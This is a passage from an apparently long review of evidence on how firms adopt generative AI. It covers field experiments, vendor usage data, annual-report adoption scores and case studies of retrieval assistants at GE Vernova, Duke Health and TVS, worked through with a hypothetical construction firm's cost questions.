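The experiment has serious weaknesses. All the free-working pairs took part in the morning and all the others in the afternoon, so tiredness or any other difference between the sessions could have affected the result. Farach and colleagues calculate that tiredness would need to have almost three times the largest effect found in earlier research to explain the whole gap, but this does not rule out other differences. In addition, a language model graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher marks. Adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

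A gap that large probably means the routine did some harm, at least on the first attempt. Half an hour is too short to show whether the pairs would have improved with practice. Theory predicts an early loss when people change how they work, and this experiment may have measured only that loss. It does show that a manager can't remove a coordination barrier just by telling two people to use AI together. The routine added coordination to a task that pairs could already do reasonably well without it.

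### Pairs from two departments

At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, small teams of research and development (R&D) and commercial staff usually come up with ideas for new products. Managers told researchers that the two sides had different cultures and struggled to find time to meet. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) tested whether generative AI could make up for these problems.

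The journal version of *The Cybernetic Teammate* covers 791 professionals who took part in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Each worked on a real problem from their own business unit and was randomly assigned to work alone or with someone from the other department, and with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Experts then rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced.

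| Who wrote the proposal | Number of proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – |
| A pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations |
| A pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 standard deviations |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, and roughly 10% better than one person without it. The benefit of AI for pairs is less certain, because the difference between pairs without AI (0.24) and pairs with it (0.39) could be due to chance. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth, at about 15%, compared with 6% for people working alone without AI. However, their lead over pairs without AI could also be due to chance.

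The result most relevant to barriers between departments is that AI largely removed the difference between the proposals of R&D and commercial staff working alone. Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that AI can help people reason beyond their own specialism. If so, a commercial manager can get from AI some of the knowledge that used to require a meeting with an R&D colleague.

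Another possible explanation is that the AI model supplied the balance in the proposals. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final versions, and two people who submit text from the same model may well sound alike, whatever they have learned about each other's field. The quality ratings suggest that the proposals were not merely bland, but they don't count against this explanation. The distinction may not matter to a company that only wants a good first proposal. It matters more when somebody has to defend the proposal to the other department or notice what is wrong with it.

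The participants' choices raise some concern about how well people judge ideas when they use AI. Everyone came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while people with AI did so about 37% of the time (random choice would give 20%). Those with AI still developed better ideas on average, because all five of their ideas were better to begin with.

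The experiment also tests only part of the barrier between departments. An estimator in the construction firm could get a useful answer from a language model about how accountants usually classify drainage costs, but the model couldn't make the firm's accounts staff book each invoice to the right job. Procter & Gamble's participants had to share knowledge for a day, but nobody had to change their routines for another department's benefit, give up part of a budget or take responsibility for a mistake. Most partners barely knew each other, so there were few old disagreements to settle. The study is good evidence that AI can make it easier to get another department's point of view, at least for early ideas, but weak evidence about getting that department to act.

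### Training and examples

A lack of skills is the barrier that firms name most often, apart from having no use for AI, and training is the usual remedy. The truck maker Scania tested training in a trial that ran for about six months in late 2024 and early 2025. One group of staff had no access to ChatGPT, another had ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and structured training, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *GenAI at work*, a summary of preliminary results presented in March 2026.

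More than 80% of participants used the tools regularly. Half of those offered training attended it. With training, the share of heavy users rose from 7% to 12%, and the share of non-users fell from 5% to 1%. Training had little room to increase the number of users, so it mainly changed how people used the tools. A director with access but no training told interviewers "I don't know where to start", while one person in the training group said the training had helped them find specific uses in their own work.

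The groups with AI also produced about three times as many ideas for two set problems, and judges who did not know who had used AI rated those ideas more highly. This result combines both groups with AI, so it does not show whether training improved the ideas. The problems concerned urban air quality and composing music, which differ from the daily work of a truck maker. About half of the group without access used generative AI for such tasks anyway, which would make the measured benefit of access too small. The summary does not give the number of participants, so it is unclear whether the smaller differences are due to chance.

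The Gap experiment also tested training, which was less successful than its headline result suggests. Later the same day, each person wrote a document alone. Before that, those who had followed the prescribed routine received training that presented Copilot as a "thought partner", while the others learned about its features. Among people who handed in a document, 77% of the thought-partner group and 62% of the others got full marks. But far fewer of the thought-partner group handed one in. Of the 194 people assigned to each group, 67 (35%) in the thought-partner group and 76 (39%) in the other produced a document with full marks. The apparent advantage may therefore come from differences in who finished the task. Farach and colleagues found no significant difference in average scores.

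Neither kind of training addresses the firms that see no use for AI. Examples from other firms might help more. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested this with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which were told how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. The largest revenue gains were among the most successful tenth, so a typical start-up should not expect its revenue to double.

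For these firms, not knowing where to apply AI was evidently a barrier, and information was enough to lower it. Start-ups, though, have few old systems and need agreement from few departments. An established builder might decide from the same examples that it wants the cost assistant, then spend a year sorting out its job numbers.

Two trials at banks should provide better evidence about established firms. *Generative AI and Technology Adoption in Organizations* (Castro, 2026), registered in July 2026, describes choosing half of a bank's branches at random and appointing an employee in each to help colleagues use an AI tool for assessing credit. *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training* covers more than 700 managers at about 300 branches of a global bank in Mexico and Spain and is due to run until June 2027. All the managers will keep access to the tools, but only those in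 some branches will receive training designed around their daily work. Because both trials assign help to whole branches, colleagues in a branch can change their habits together, which few workers in the Copilot trial could do.

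## What usage records and company filings show

Suppliers' usage records, companies' annual reports and job advertisements show what firms do of their own accord rather than in an experiment, often for thousands of firms over several years. But each source covers only part of the economy. Most of these data would leave out an unlisted construction firm with a hundred staff that buys ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

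### Growth in ChatGPT Enterprise

Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among customers who already used it in June, the amount rose nearly fourfold. Existing and new customers therefore each added about three times the June total, or about half of the growth.

Use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, however long they had had the product. This makes it less likely that growth among existing customers came mainly from staff learning by using the tool, since the oldest customers should then have accelerated first. A better model or a new feature would fit the timing, although the researchers do not identify the cause. They measured use in tokens, the pieces of words that a model produces, so longer answers would raise the total even if nobody asked more questions.

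Chatterji and colleagues matched job titles to 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each had adopted the product. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users, executives 9%, and finance and marketing staff 5% each. Many users had no usable job title. Use had evidently spread beyond the technical departments. However, the records do not include the number of employees in each role, so they can't show which staff were most likely to use the product. The sample also leaves out organisations that gave it up within six months, where barriers may have mattered most.

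For 973 of these organisations, software sorted the messages by task. In a given week, more than half of the users used AI to write documentation or technical text, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. These tasks and communication were among the most common in every major industry. Users in finance were more likely to try tax questions, and users in retail were more likely to try marketing than those in manufacturing, but most messages in every industry concerned much the same office work. This pattern agrees with the surveys, in which firms of all kinds mainly used AI for administration and marketing. The task data do not show whether firms had integrated AI into their workflows, because a request to draft a reply to a supplier looks the same whether it is a one-off or part of a routine.

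### The companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise

Chatterji and colleagues also compared several hundred American listed companies that had the product with nearly 12,000 that did not:

| Median company in 2024 | With ChatGPT Enterprise | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

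Size alone could explain much of this, so Chatterji and colleagues controlled for employment, revenue per employee and industry. Companies that had spent more per employee by 2021 on research or on selling, general and administrative costs (SG&A) were still more likely to adopt the product in 2024 or 2025. The researchers treat SG&A as a rough measure of investment in the organisation because it includes management and administration costs.

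Theories of readiness predict this pattern, and ChatGPT can't have caused the earlier spending because it did not exist in 2021. But SG&A also pays for salespeople, accountants and personnel staff. A company with many office workers has more use for a language model, however well the company is run, so the link may reflect demand for the tool rather than readiness to use it. Good management could also explain both the spending and the adoption.

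The evidence is weaker for firms outside the software industry. When the researchers left out the information sector and the sectors that do the most research, the link with SG&A halved and could have been due to chance. The excluded sectors include most of manufacturing, so the remaining sample provides little evidence about factories either. The link with research spending remained but was small.

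Companies with more machinery and buildings per employee were generally less likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, even among non-technology companies. The difference almost disappeared between companies in the same narrowly defined industry, so it seems to come mainly from the kind of work an industry does. This fits the idea that language models have fewer uses in physical production.

The comparison also depends on who sells the tool, so a manufacturer that gave Microsoft Copilot to all its office staff would count as a non-adopter. OpenAI included only a random sample of its listed customers, to protect commercially sensitive information, so outsiders can't calculate what share of companies had bought its product. Buying a tool did not guarantee wide use. Larger companies were more likely to adopt OpenAI's product but had fewer weekly users per employee, and in the Copilot trial only about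 37% of licensed workers were still using the tool in the final months.

### Deep adoption in annual reports

Companies' annual reports provide a measure of AI adoption that does not depend on one supplier. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used them in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* to study 510 companies from the S&P 500, an index of large listed American companies, between 2016 and 2025. The law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, which should discourage exaggeration. The researchers work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, and a charitable foundation supported the study.

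They used a list of keywords to find the paragraphs about AI, then had the language model GPT-5-mini score each company for each year:

| Score | What the annual report contains | Share of companies in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign that the company uses AI | 18% |
| 2 | Exploration or early preparation | 15% |
| 3 | AI in particular products or processes | 45% |
| 4 | AI in production, with expected savings or revenue | 10% |
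| 5 | AI at the core of the strategy and embedded across the business | 11% |

Outside technology and finance, the share of companies with the top score rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025. In the technology sector it rose from 13.5% to 50%, and technology companies made up two-thirds of all top scorers. These figures are slightly inconsistent. Half of the 76 technology companies is 38, which leaves about 19 top scorers among some 420 other companies, or 4.5% rather than 5.7%. By either figure, only about one in twenty large non-technology companies had the top score.

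Most of the others scored in the middle. Among banks, 85% scored 3 and none scored 5. Nearly half of the utilities gave no sign of using AI, and no company in the materials sector, which includes steel and chemicals, scored above 3.

The difference between a score of 3 and a score of 4 depends heavily on how a company writes about AI. The payments company Fiserv reported using AI for customer service and fraud prevention, and scored 3 for 2024. To score 4, it would need to connect those uses to expected savings or revenue. Yu and colleagues call level 3 the "pilot phase", but a company at this level may well use its AI systems every day. A company can also use AI without mentioning it. Netflix scored 1 in every year, although it has long used machine learning to recommend films. Tyson Foods scored 4 in 2023 and 1 in the next two years, which looks more like the company changed its wording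 than removed its AI systems.

Some high scores also reflect what a company sells. Nvidia, which makes chips for AI systems, scored 5 in every year from 2016. Part of the technology sector's lead presumably comes from companies that sell AI, and that part is of little use for predicting how a manufacturer or retailer would reorganise its work.

Across industries, the scores have a correlation of 0.76 with the Census Bureau's figures on AI use. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to which industries are ahead, but industry averages can't show whether any one company's score is accurate.

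### Little sign of higher revenue per employee

Yu and colleagues also compared each company's results in years with different scores, allowing for changes that affected all companies. Outside the technology sector, a company's estimated revenue per employee was almost exactly the same with the top score as with a score of 1. The margin of error runs from about 7% lower to 8% higher, so the study could easily have missed a gain of 5%.

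The researchers report no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, but this holds only for the two highest scores. At scores of 2 and 3, revenue per employee was about 4% lower than at a score of 1, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. This resembles the initial dip in the productivity J-curve, without the later rise above the starting point. However, revenue per employee is a crude measure because it falls when a company hires ahead of expected growth and rises when it outsources work, regardless of efficiency.

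Profits appear to follow the full J-curve. Outside the technology sector, net profit as a share of revenue was 2.7 percentage points lower at a score of 3 than at 1, but 12.6 points higher at 5. The second figure rests on very few companies, including the vaccine maker Moderna. Moderna scored 3 from 2018 to 2020, when it was making heavy losses, and 5 in 2021, when its Covid-19 vaccine made it highly profitable. A company like that could produce part of the curve even if AI contributed nothing. Yu and colleagues treat all their results as associations rather than effects of AI.

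### Remote work and hiring for generative AI

If organisational capability helps firms adopt AI, firms that had already reorganised their work around another new technology should find it easier. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, tested this with remote work, using a nearly complete collection of American online job advertisements. For each firm, he measured the share of advertisements from January 2021 to September 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work, and the share from the year to September 2024 that mentioned generative AI.

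A simple comparison would mislead if innovative firms tend to adopt both remote work and generative AI. Schubert therefore looked for firms that had been under pressure to offer remote work for reasons unrelated to how innovative they were. Before the pandemic, some firms happened to hire in cities where many other employers had jobs that people could do from home. When the pandemic came, those employers could offer remote work, so firms competing with them for staff had to offer it too if their own jobs allowed it. Schubert compared firms that had similar kinds of jobs and similar earlier hiring for technical skills but faced different amounts of this pressure.

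He estimates that a 10-percentage-point increase in remote hiring raised the share of job advertisements mentioning generative AI by 0.4 percentage points. The average firm mentioned it in only about 0.1% of advertisements, so the estimate is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The effect was about half as large when technology companies were excluded.

The method works only if the pressure to offer remote work affected AI hiring through remote work alone. In support of this, the pressure did not predict which firms were increasing their hiring for AI skills before the pandemic. The result also held when Schubert excluded San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle, where hiring for generative AI was most common.

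Some of his other findings support the capability explanation. Remote hiring led firms to advertise for more managers and people with data skills, and its effect on AI hiring was stronger in firms that had already been hiring for data science. A firm that had put its files online and hired people to maintain them would have had less left to do to adopt generative AI when it arrived.

Yet each point of remote hiring had more than twice the effect in firms that later required staff to come into the office. Schubert takes such a requirement as a sign that the firm had adapted poorly to remote work. He suggests that these firms invested in generative AI partly to automate work they had trouble coordinating at a distance. If so, an organisational weakness can encourage adoption, contrary to the view that capability always comes first.

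The two explanations are compatible if a firm's weakness gives it a reason to try AI and its capability determines how well that goes. A construction firm whose site and office staff rarely speak has more to gain from an assistant that finds the reason for a cost overrun, but it is also less likely to have written that reason down. Schubert's data can't show whether such a firm would succeed with AI, because job advertisements record only an intention to hire.

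The finding about office requirements is also less secure than the main result. Schubert took the requirements from a crowdsourced website and matched them to listed companies. Every firm without a recorded requirement, including small private firms, went into the other group, so the difference may partly be between large listed companies and all other firms. An office requirement may also reflect only a chief executive's preference for seeing people at their desks. Schubert calls this part of the evidence suggestive.

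Job advertisements also miss firms whose existing staff use a chatbot, and they do not give a firm's reasons. To study those reasons, Schubert used a language model to classify what companies told investors in conference calls. In 47% of the calls that showed evidence of generative AI adoption, companies said earlier work on machine learning or analytics had helped, and in 44% they said existing data systems had. Executives have an interest in presenting past spending as farsighted, however, and without similar answers from companies that failed to adopt AI, it is impossible to tell whether those companies lacked such experience or systems.

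### Company context in Anthropic's records

Anthropic sells firms access to its Claude models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests without anyone typing into a chat window. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's data on these requests for the *Anthropic Economic Index report*. In 77% of business uses, the customer gave Claude a task to complete with little back-and-forth, compared with about half of uses on the Claude.ai website. API use is therefore closer to workflow integration than ordinary chat is.

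Usage records are less informative about firms outside the software industry. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that about 44% of API use involved coding, compared with 36% of use on Claude.ai. Anthropic found that office and administrative tasks were also more common through the API, and these tasks could come from any kind of firm. But a shop that buys a customer service product built on Claude would probably appear in the records only through the software company that made the product.

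As firms hand more work to agents, counting messages also becomes a poorer way to measure use. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code, an agent designed mainly for programmers. Someone who delegated a whole article to the agent would therefore look like a lighter user, by message count, than someone who produced one through chat.

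Appel and colleagues also found that the tasks businesses most often used the API for tended to cost more than less common ones. They infer that a model's capabilities matter more to businesses than its price. That may be true of firms already paying for the API, but the data would not include firms that decided it was too expensive.

Appel and colleagues suggest that complex uses depend on giving the model the right context, meaning the background information it needs for a particular task, and that "costly data modernization" may therefore hold some firms back. The construction firm's cost assistant would be one such use.

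The API records support the suggestion only indirectly, because they contain only the information that customers sent. A firm that could not find or combine its invoices and site records would have had nothing to send, so its failure would not appear in Anthropic's data. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to attribute the limit to its customers' data rather than to its models.

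## Case studies of connecting company data to language models

A firm that can't connect its invoices and site records to a model doesn't appear in a supplier's usage data. Case studies can show what happened inside the firm. But most are written by the people who built the system, and few people write up a project they abandoned, so case studies are better evidence of where faults arise than of how often projects succeed.

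### From company records to an answer

Before an assistant can answer from a firm's records, the firm has to find the right sources, extract their contents, reconcile names and versions, and carry over the access rules. The assistant then retrieves passages and writes an answer, and someone has to keep everything current.

People often pass around a copy of a record without knowing where the original is. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant that the energy equipment maker GE Vernova built for two gas power plants to help engineers trace what could make a turbine shut down. The developers started from a 6,979-page PDF of control diagrams because engineers routinely exchanged it. They consulted the controls engineers only after this failed, and learned that the original software could export the same structure as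 a table. The people who work with the records every day therefore need to help choose the sources. In the construction firm, these are the estimators, who know where the tenders are.

Extraction turns files into text and tables that software can search, but it can lose the structure that shows what a number means. In the power plant project, an AI model read each page of the PDF as an image. Only 51% of the connections it extracted were right, partly because it reported components on pages without diagrams and lost connections that ran from one page to the next. The model got 75% of the equations exactly right in a sample of 100 pages, but only 36% in the whole document. Processing the whole document took 3.1 hours on four specialised chips, whereas loading the exported table took less than 10 seconds. IT staff can run an extraction, but someone who knows the documents has to check the results,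 including those from routine pages.

The next step is to work out which records refer to the same thing. Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, interviewed 13 practitioners between April and June 2025 about systems they had helped to build. Two practitioners had trouble telling whether two entries were the same thing or only shared a name, and one found the same abbreviation standing for different things in different documents. At the power plants, one component name appears in more than 150 places, so the assistant lists the candidates and the engineer picks the one they meant. A programmer can build such a list but needs the departments that keep the records to say which entries match.

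Versions cause a similar problem, because old and new versions of a document contain nearly the same words. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on software manuals and amended British laws. In results updated in 2026, ordinary retrieval answered 34–58% of the software questions correctly, depending on the model, and 21–26% of the legal ones. With one model, labelling each passage with its version and filtering by that label raised accuracy on the software questions from 40.5% to 85.5%. Most of the questions depended on versions by design, so everyday questions should go wrong less often. The filter also needs reliable labels, so whoever issues a document has to mark which version is in force.

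Documents copied into a search index can lose their access rules unless the index stores the rules with each passage. Five of the 13 practitioners named access as a challenge. Once someone has decided what the rules are, the system's owner and the security staff have to copy the rules into the index.

A typical retrieval system cuts documents into short pieces and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question and picks the pieces whose numbers are closest. The most common failure is that it misses the piece containing the answer. This can happen even with a small collection. *FactoryLLM* (2026) describes a maintenance chatbot at the manufacturer Bosch that covered only 49 documents from five production stations, yet ordinary retrieval had low precision on maintenance questions. IT staff can adjust the size of the pieces, but they need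 test questions from people who know the right answers.

A model can also misread the right evidence. Duke Health, a group of hospitals in North Carolina, built an assistant called Scout that answers questions about a patient's record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians testing Scout in April 2026 found that it sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added up the doses wrongly. The results looked plausible, so only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. The developers then told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate doses. They also found that a search could fail partway through and leave Scout to answer without evidence, so they added a check just before it writes its answer.

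Finally, firms have to update the index when records or people's access rights change. If the system keeps a deleted tender or lets a former accounts clerk search the payroll, the fault may appear months after the project team has moved on, so a named person has to look after the system. Brehme and colleagues' interviewees advised retesting it after any change to the data or the software.

### The same question with different faults

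Suppose the last school, whose groundworks the estimators asked about, is job 2217 in the accounts and Mill Lane in the site records. The first tender allowed £180,000 for groundworks. The client then asked for a bigger car park, and the firm issued a revised tender that raised the groundworks figure to £230,000. The invoices came to £310,000. The right answer is that the groundworks went £80,000 over the revised tender because of the flooded week and the drainage change.

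| Fault | What the search finds | What the assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has matched the two names | The invoices and tender for job 2217, but not the Mill Lane records | £80,000 over, with no reason or a guessed one |
| The search returns the superseded tender | An allowance of £180,000 | £130,000 over |
| The index ignores access rules | Individual pay records | A site manager who asks about labour costs sees what colleagues earn |
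| The firm blocks site managers from all accounts data | Nothing from the accounts | The site manager gets no cost figures at all |

If the assistant reports that it has found no reason, the estimator can phone the site manager. A guess does more harm because the assistant might cite the price of concrete, and the estimator might then allow for higher concrete prices in the next bid but not for wet ground.

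Using a superseded tender is the hardest fault to notice, because every figure in the answer comes from a genuine document. A link to the source helps only if the estimator knows that a later tender exists. Otherwise the firm may overprice its next tender by £50,000, for a car park that the last client paid for, and lose the job.

The site manager needs the total labour cost of the job but should not see individual pay. If the accounts package stores both in one table, the accounts staff have to separate them. Otherwise the firm must either reveal individual pay or withhold the total. The other two repairs are small, since the firm can match the names with a two-column list and mark the tender by adding one word to its file name.

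### TVS Sidekick

TVS Supply Chain Solutions UK, which manages logistics for other companies, set up its own AI team instead of buying from an outside supplier. *TVS Sidekick* (Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) describes the assistant the team built. Three of the six researchers worked for the company.

Staff ask Sidekick questions in Microsoft Teams. It draws on documents in SharePoint (Microsoft's file-sharing system), the software developers' project records, the company's program code and its website. It updates its index every hour. A language model splits each question into tasks and chooses a source for each task. The system then retrieves the ten closest passages, and a model writes the answer. Program code is hard to search by meaning, so the index also includes a description of each code file, written by a model.

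TVS monitored use of Sidekick from March to June 2025. Staff sent more than 500 prompts in the first two months and more than 250 in the next two. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe this as continued use, although it looks like a decline. Keen users sent between 46 and 253 queries each, and occasional users sent fewer than 20 on average. Conversations rarely went beyond five questions, and daily average response times sometimes reached 46 seconds. By comparison, *EvidenT* (2026) describes a pilot at another company in which 55 users sent about 4,000 queries in one month. The most common questions at TVS were about SharePoint documents. The second most common were questions that Sidekick answered without company data, so some staff were apparently using it as an ordinary chatbot.

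In March and April 2025 the company also interviewed 24 members of its IT department. Sixteen valued Sidekick's search, which they found faster than searching SharePoint by hand, and liked its list of sources. Ten found it good at explaining how the business worked. Its main failure was with old code. Thirteen said the answers lacked technical detail, especially developers working in an older programming language with little documentation. Sidekick helped them start to understand a program's main functions but could not answer more specific questions. A model can read old code and describe what it does, but it cannot retrieve a programmer's reasons for writing it that way if nobody recorded them.

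The staff had no major worries about privacy, provided the tool had the right information and access levels. Some wanted it to ask clarifying questions when a request was ambiguous, as the power plant assistant does.

None of this shows whether Sidekick's answers were correct or saved time, because the company measured neither. The interviews also covered only IT staff, although the most active users included people who manage bids. The TVS case is good evidence that a logistics firm can connect several of its systems to a language model and that some staff will find the result useful, but it is weak evidence that the investment paid off.

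### Scout at Duke Health

The evidence for Scout is better. In a randomised trial from September to December 2025, clinicians in seven specialties each worked with and without it. Scout cut the time to complete a task by 37.6%, with a margin of error from about 31% to 44%. The answers were more complete and, by a standard set in advance, no less accurate. Reviewers checked 187 of Scout's claims and found none that it had made up, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. That rate excludes other errors, such as a wrongly added dose.

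By 6 August 2026, 2,635 people had used Scout for 80,465 tasks. The busiest fifth of users accounted for 59% of the tasks. Among people who had started early enough to be followed for six months, 46% used it in the sixth month. Duke's innovation institute both built and evaluated the tool, and the usage study did not measure effects on patients or revenue.

Scout avoided much of the work that the construction firm would face. A doctor opens it from a patient's chart, and it searches only that patient's record, so it does not have to work out whether records in two systems belong to the same person. The hospital's record system already controlled who could open which chart, and Duke had an earlier project for extracting the data. A builder could copy part of this design by making estimators choose a job before they ask a question, but someone would still have to link that job to its invoices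 and site records.

Even with these advantages, Duke's security review ran from January to April 2026. It found that an early standalone version relied on the hospital's record system to check who could see a patient's data, instead of checking this itself. The developers fixed that before the wider launch. Testers tried to extract one patient's data while working on another's, but did not succeed.

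### Knowledge that no document holds

An assistant can retrieve the right passages and still miss what the user needs. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals in the United States and Canada who often used generative AI. Most worked outside software, including a physician, an accountant, a pharmacist and an animator. They described their work, and many shared their screens to show how they used the tools.

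Moss and colleagues identify two ways in which tools mishandle a user's situation. In "context rot", the tool keeps using information that is no longer relevant. For example, a biologist once told a chatbot that a laboratory technology suited an experiment, and it kept recommending that technology when he later asked for new ideas. In "context collapse", the tool mixes situations that the user keeps apart. A radiologist asked about a middle-aged man and got answers about children's diseases. The same could happen to a lawyer whose two clients have similar documents.

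AI companies have mostly responded by giving models more data, such as past conversations, files and calendars. Moss and colleagues argue that this may not help, because the data don't show what matters for a given task. The physician wants plain language in a note for a patient and technical language in a summary for colleagues, even when both come from the same records. A web writer knows that clients now rarely ask for revisions, so an adequate draft will do. People often work out what matters while they talk, and their purpose can change halfway through.

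The construction firm also has knowledge that may not be written down. An estimator may know that one client pays promptly for late changes while another disputes every one, or that the director wants to bid for a job only to stay on the client's list. If no document records this, indexing another ten years of files will not supply it, and will make the search more likely to return old tenders instead of the current one.

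However, some of this knowledge is unwritten only because nobody has asked for it. The estimator could tell the assistant about the client in one sentence. Moss and colleagues recommend that tools ask users whether old information still applies, and that developers set a period after which stored information expires. These remedies could help with a forgotten preference, but they would help less with knowledge that the estimator would rather not put in writing, such as the real reason for a bid.

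The researchers chose the 15 interviewees from 235 eligible applicants, favouring a range of jobs and frequent use, so all of them had already adopted generative AI. Their interviews can show how poor context creates extra work, but not whether it stops others from adopting the technology. The interviewees' experience could bias the results in either direction, since they have had more chances to see failures but have also learned to avoid them, for example by keeping a separate conversation for each client.

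Most of the examples also involve general chatbots rather than assistants connected to company records, and a few come from private life. Weak models may explain some of the failures. The radiologist sometimes got better answers after repeating that the patient was a middle-aged man, a reminder a better model might not have needed. The researchers did not test whether more data improved the results, so their argument that it won't is plausible but unproven.

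### Clean the data first, or start with one use?

Firms that accept that their records need work must decide whether to clean all of their data before they introduce an assistant, or to choose one use and clean only the data that use needs.

The main argument for starting with one use is that it avoids work. Suppose the construction firm has 400 past jobs, and matching each across its systems takes two hours. Matching them all would take 800 hours. If the estimators mostly ask about schools, and the firm has built 30 of them in the past ten years, matching only those would take 60 hours. The estimators' first questions would also reveal faults that a general clean-up might miss, such as the two tenders for Mill Lane.

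One argument for cleaning data first is that some of the work serves every later use. If the estimators invent their own project names for the assistant, and the marketing department does the same a year later, the firm will have four sets of names instead of two. For this reason, one of Brehme and colleagues' interviewees recommended a single system of identities for the whole organisation. A pilot on a few tidy files can also make the later work look easier than it is. Three interviewees said that a basic system gave good results quickly but that real company data were far more complex.

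Taken together, the interviewees advised choosing a narrow use first, then selecting the data for it, and then putting a lot of effort into preparing those data. Much of the apparent dispute is therefore about how much data to clean, since both sides expect the firm to clean data before it relies on the answers. But this advice has had little testing. Most of the interviewees worked in software or consulting, and 12 of the 13 rated their systems below the level of a working prototype in real operation. No one compared firms that had taken these steps in different orders.

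*AI Engineering Blueprint for On-Premises Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) proposes a design in which a firm can begin with basic retrieval and add access control and monitoring later. Delaying access control is safe if the system holds only documents that every employee may read, such as safety manuals, but a system connected to an accounts package that contains salaries needs it from the start.

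The construction firm would probably do best to first clean the records for the 30 schools that the cost assistant needs, then decide who can have access before anyone uses it, and give each new job the same number in all its systems. Numbering jobs this way takes little effort and keeps the backlog of records to clean from growing. Cleaning all the records first makes more sense for a firm that already has several uses in mind for them.

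### What longer context windows and searching agents have changed

A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) lists windows of between 200,000 and 1 million tokens for the models it covers, and the smallest holds roughly 150,000 English words. If a site manager wrote 300 words a day for 200 days, the whole record of the Mill Lane job would come to 60,000 words, so a model could read all of it. The record no longer needs to be split into passages, which risks missing the one about the flood.

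A firm's entire archive still won't fit in a language model's context window, and processing more text costs more. At Duke, the median task that searched a patient's whole history cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for one limited to 30 days. The developers removed the shortcut for searching the whole history, although doctors could still enter the dates by hand. Cost is becoming a weaker objection, since the median across all tasks fell from $1.35 in February 2026 to $0.09 in the 30 days to 23 September.

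*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) explains that the language model has no part in retrieval in the original form of RAG. An agent, by contrast, can choose among tools such as company search engines and database queries, look at the results and search again. Many agents connect to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *EHR-MCP* (2025) reports that Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues used MCP to connect GPT-4.1, an older model, to the patient database at a hospital in Japan. The model consistently chose and ran the right tools for six tasks, though the test covered only eight patients.

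An agent could overcome the first fault in the construction example on its own. It might find an invoice for job 2217 with a delivery address in Mill Lane, then search the site records for that street. Searching the original systems also avoids the delay of updating a separate index. But the agent has to match the job to the street again for each question, and may get it wrong if the firm has built two schools in the same street.

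Superseded documents remain a problem. Stuhlmann and colleagues argue that neither agents nor longer context windows solve it, because the model still receives conflicting versions. They did not test agents, and a capable one could open both versions of a tender and compare the dates. But the latest version may be a draft the client never accepted, and unless someone has marked the agreed one, the agent has no reliable way to identify it.

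Access control matters more when an agent can reach the systems directly. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering*, interviewed 20 practitioners at eight finance and internet companies. Only 30% of teams had detailed permissions for each connection, and most of the others distinguished only between administrators and ordinary users. With only those two roles, a construction firm could not show site managers the job costs while hiding the pay records. All 20 practitioners also said that the hardest part of fixing a fault was locating it. They used and valued the protocol, so hostility to the technology is unlikely to explain their complaints.

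Not every use needs an agent. GE Vernova's developers first let an agent plan its own searches, then replaced it with fixed queries for the eight kinds of request that the assistant accepts. In a test with 40 questions, the fixed queries used about a twentieth of the tokens and took a third of the time. The construction firm could also use fixed queries for standard questions, such as how a job's final cost compared with its tender. An agent would be more useful for finding out why the two differed, as long as the site manager had recorded the reason, such as a flood on the site.

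## Case studies of coordination between departments

Estimators want to know why costs rose, but the site managers who would have to record the reasons don't usually work for them. Two interview studies describe how organisations handle this kind of dependence between departments. One covers the Nordic broadcaster TV 2, and the other covers 16 companies.

### Separate experiments at TV 2

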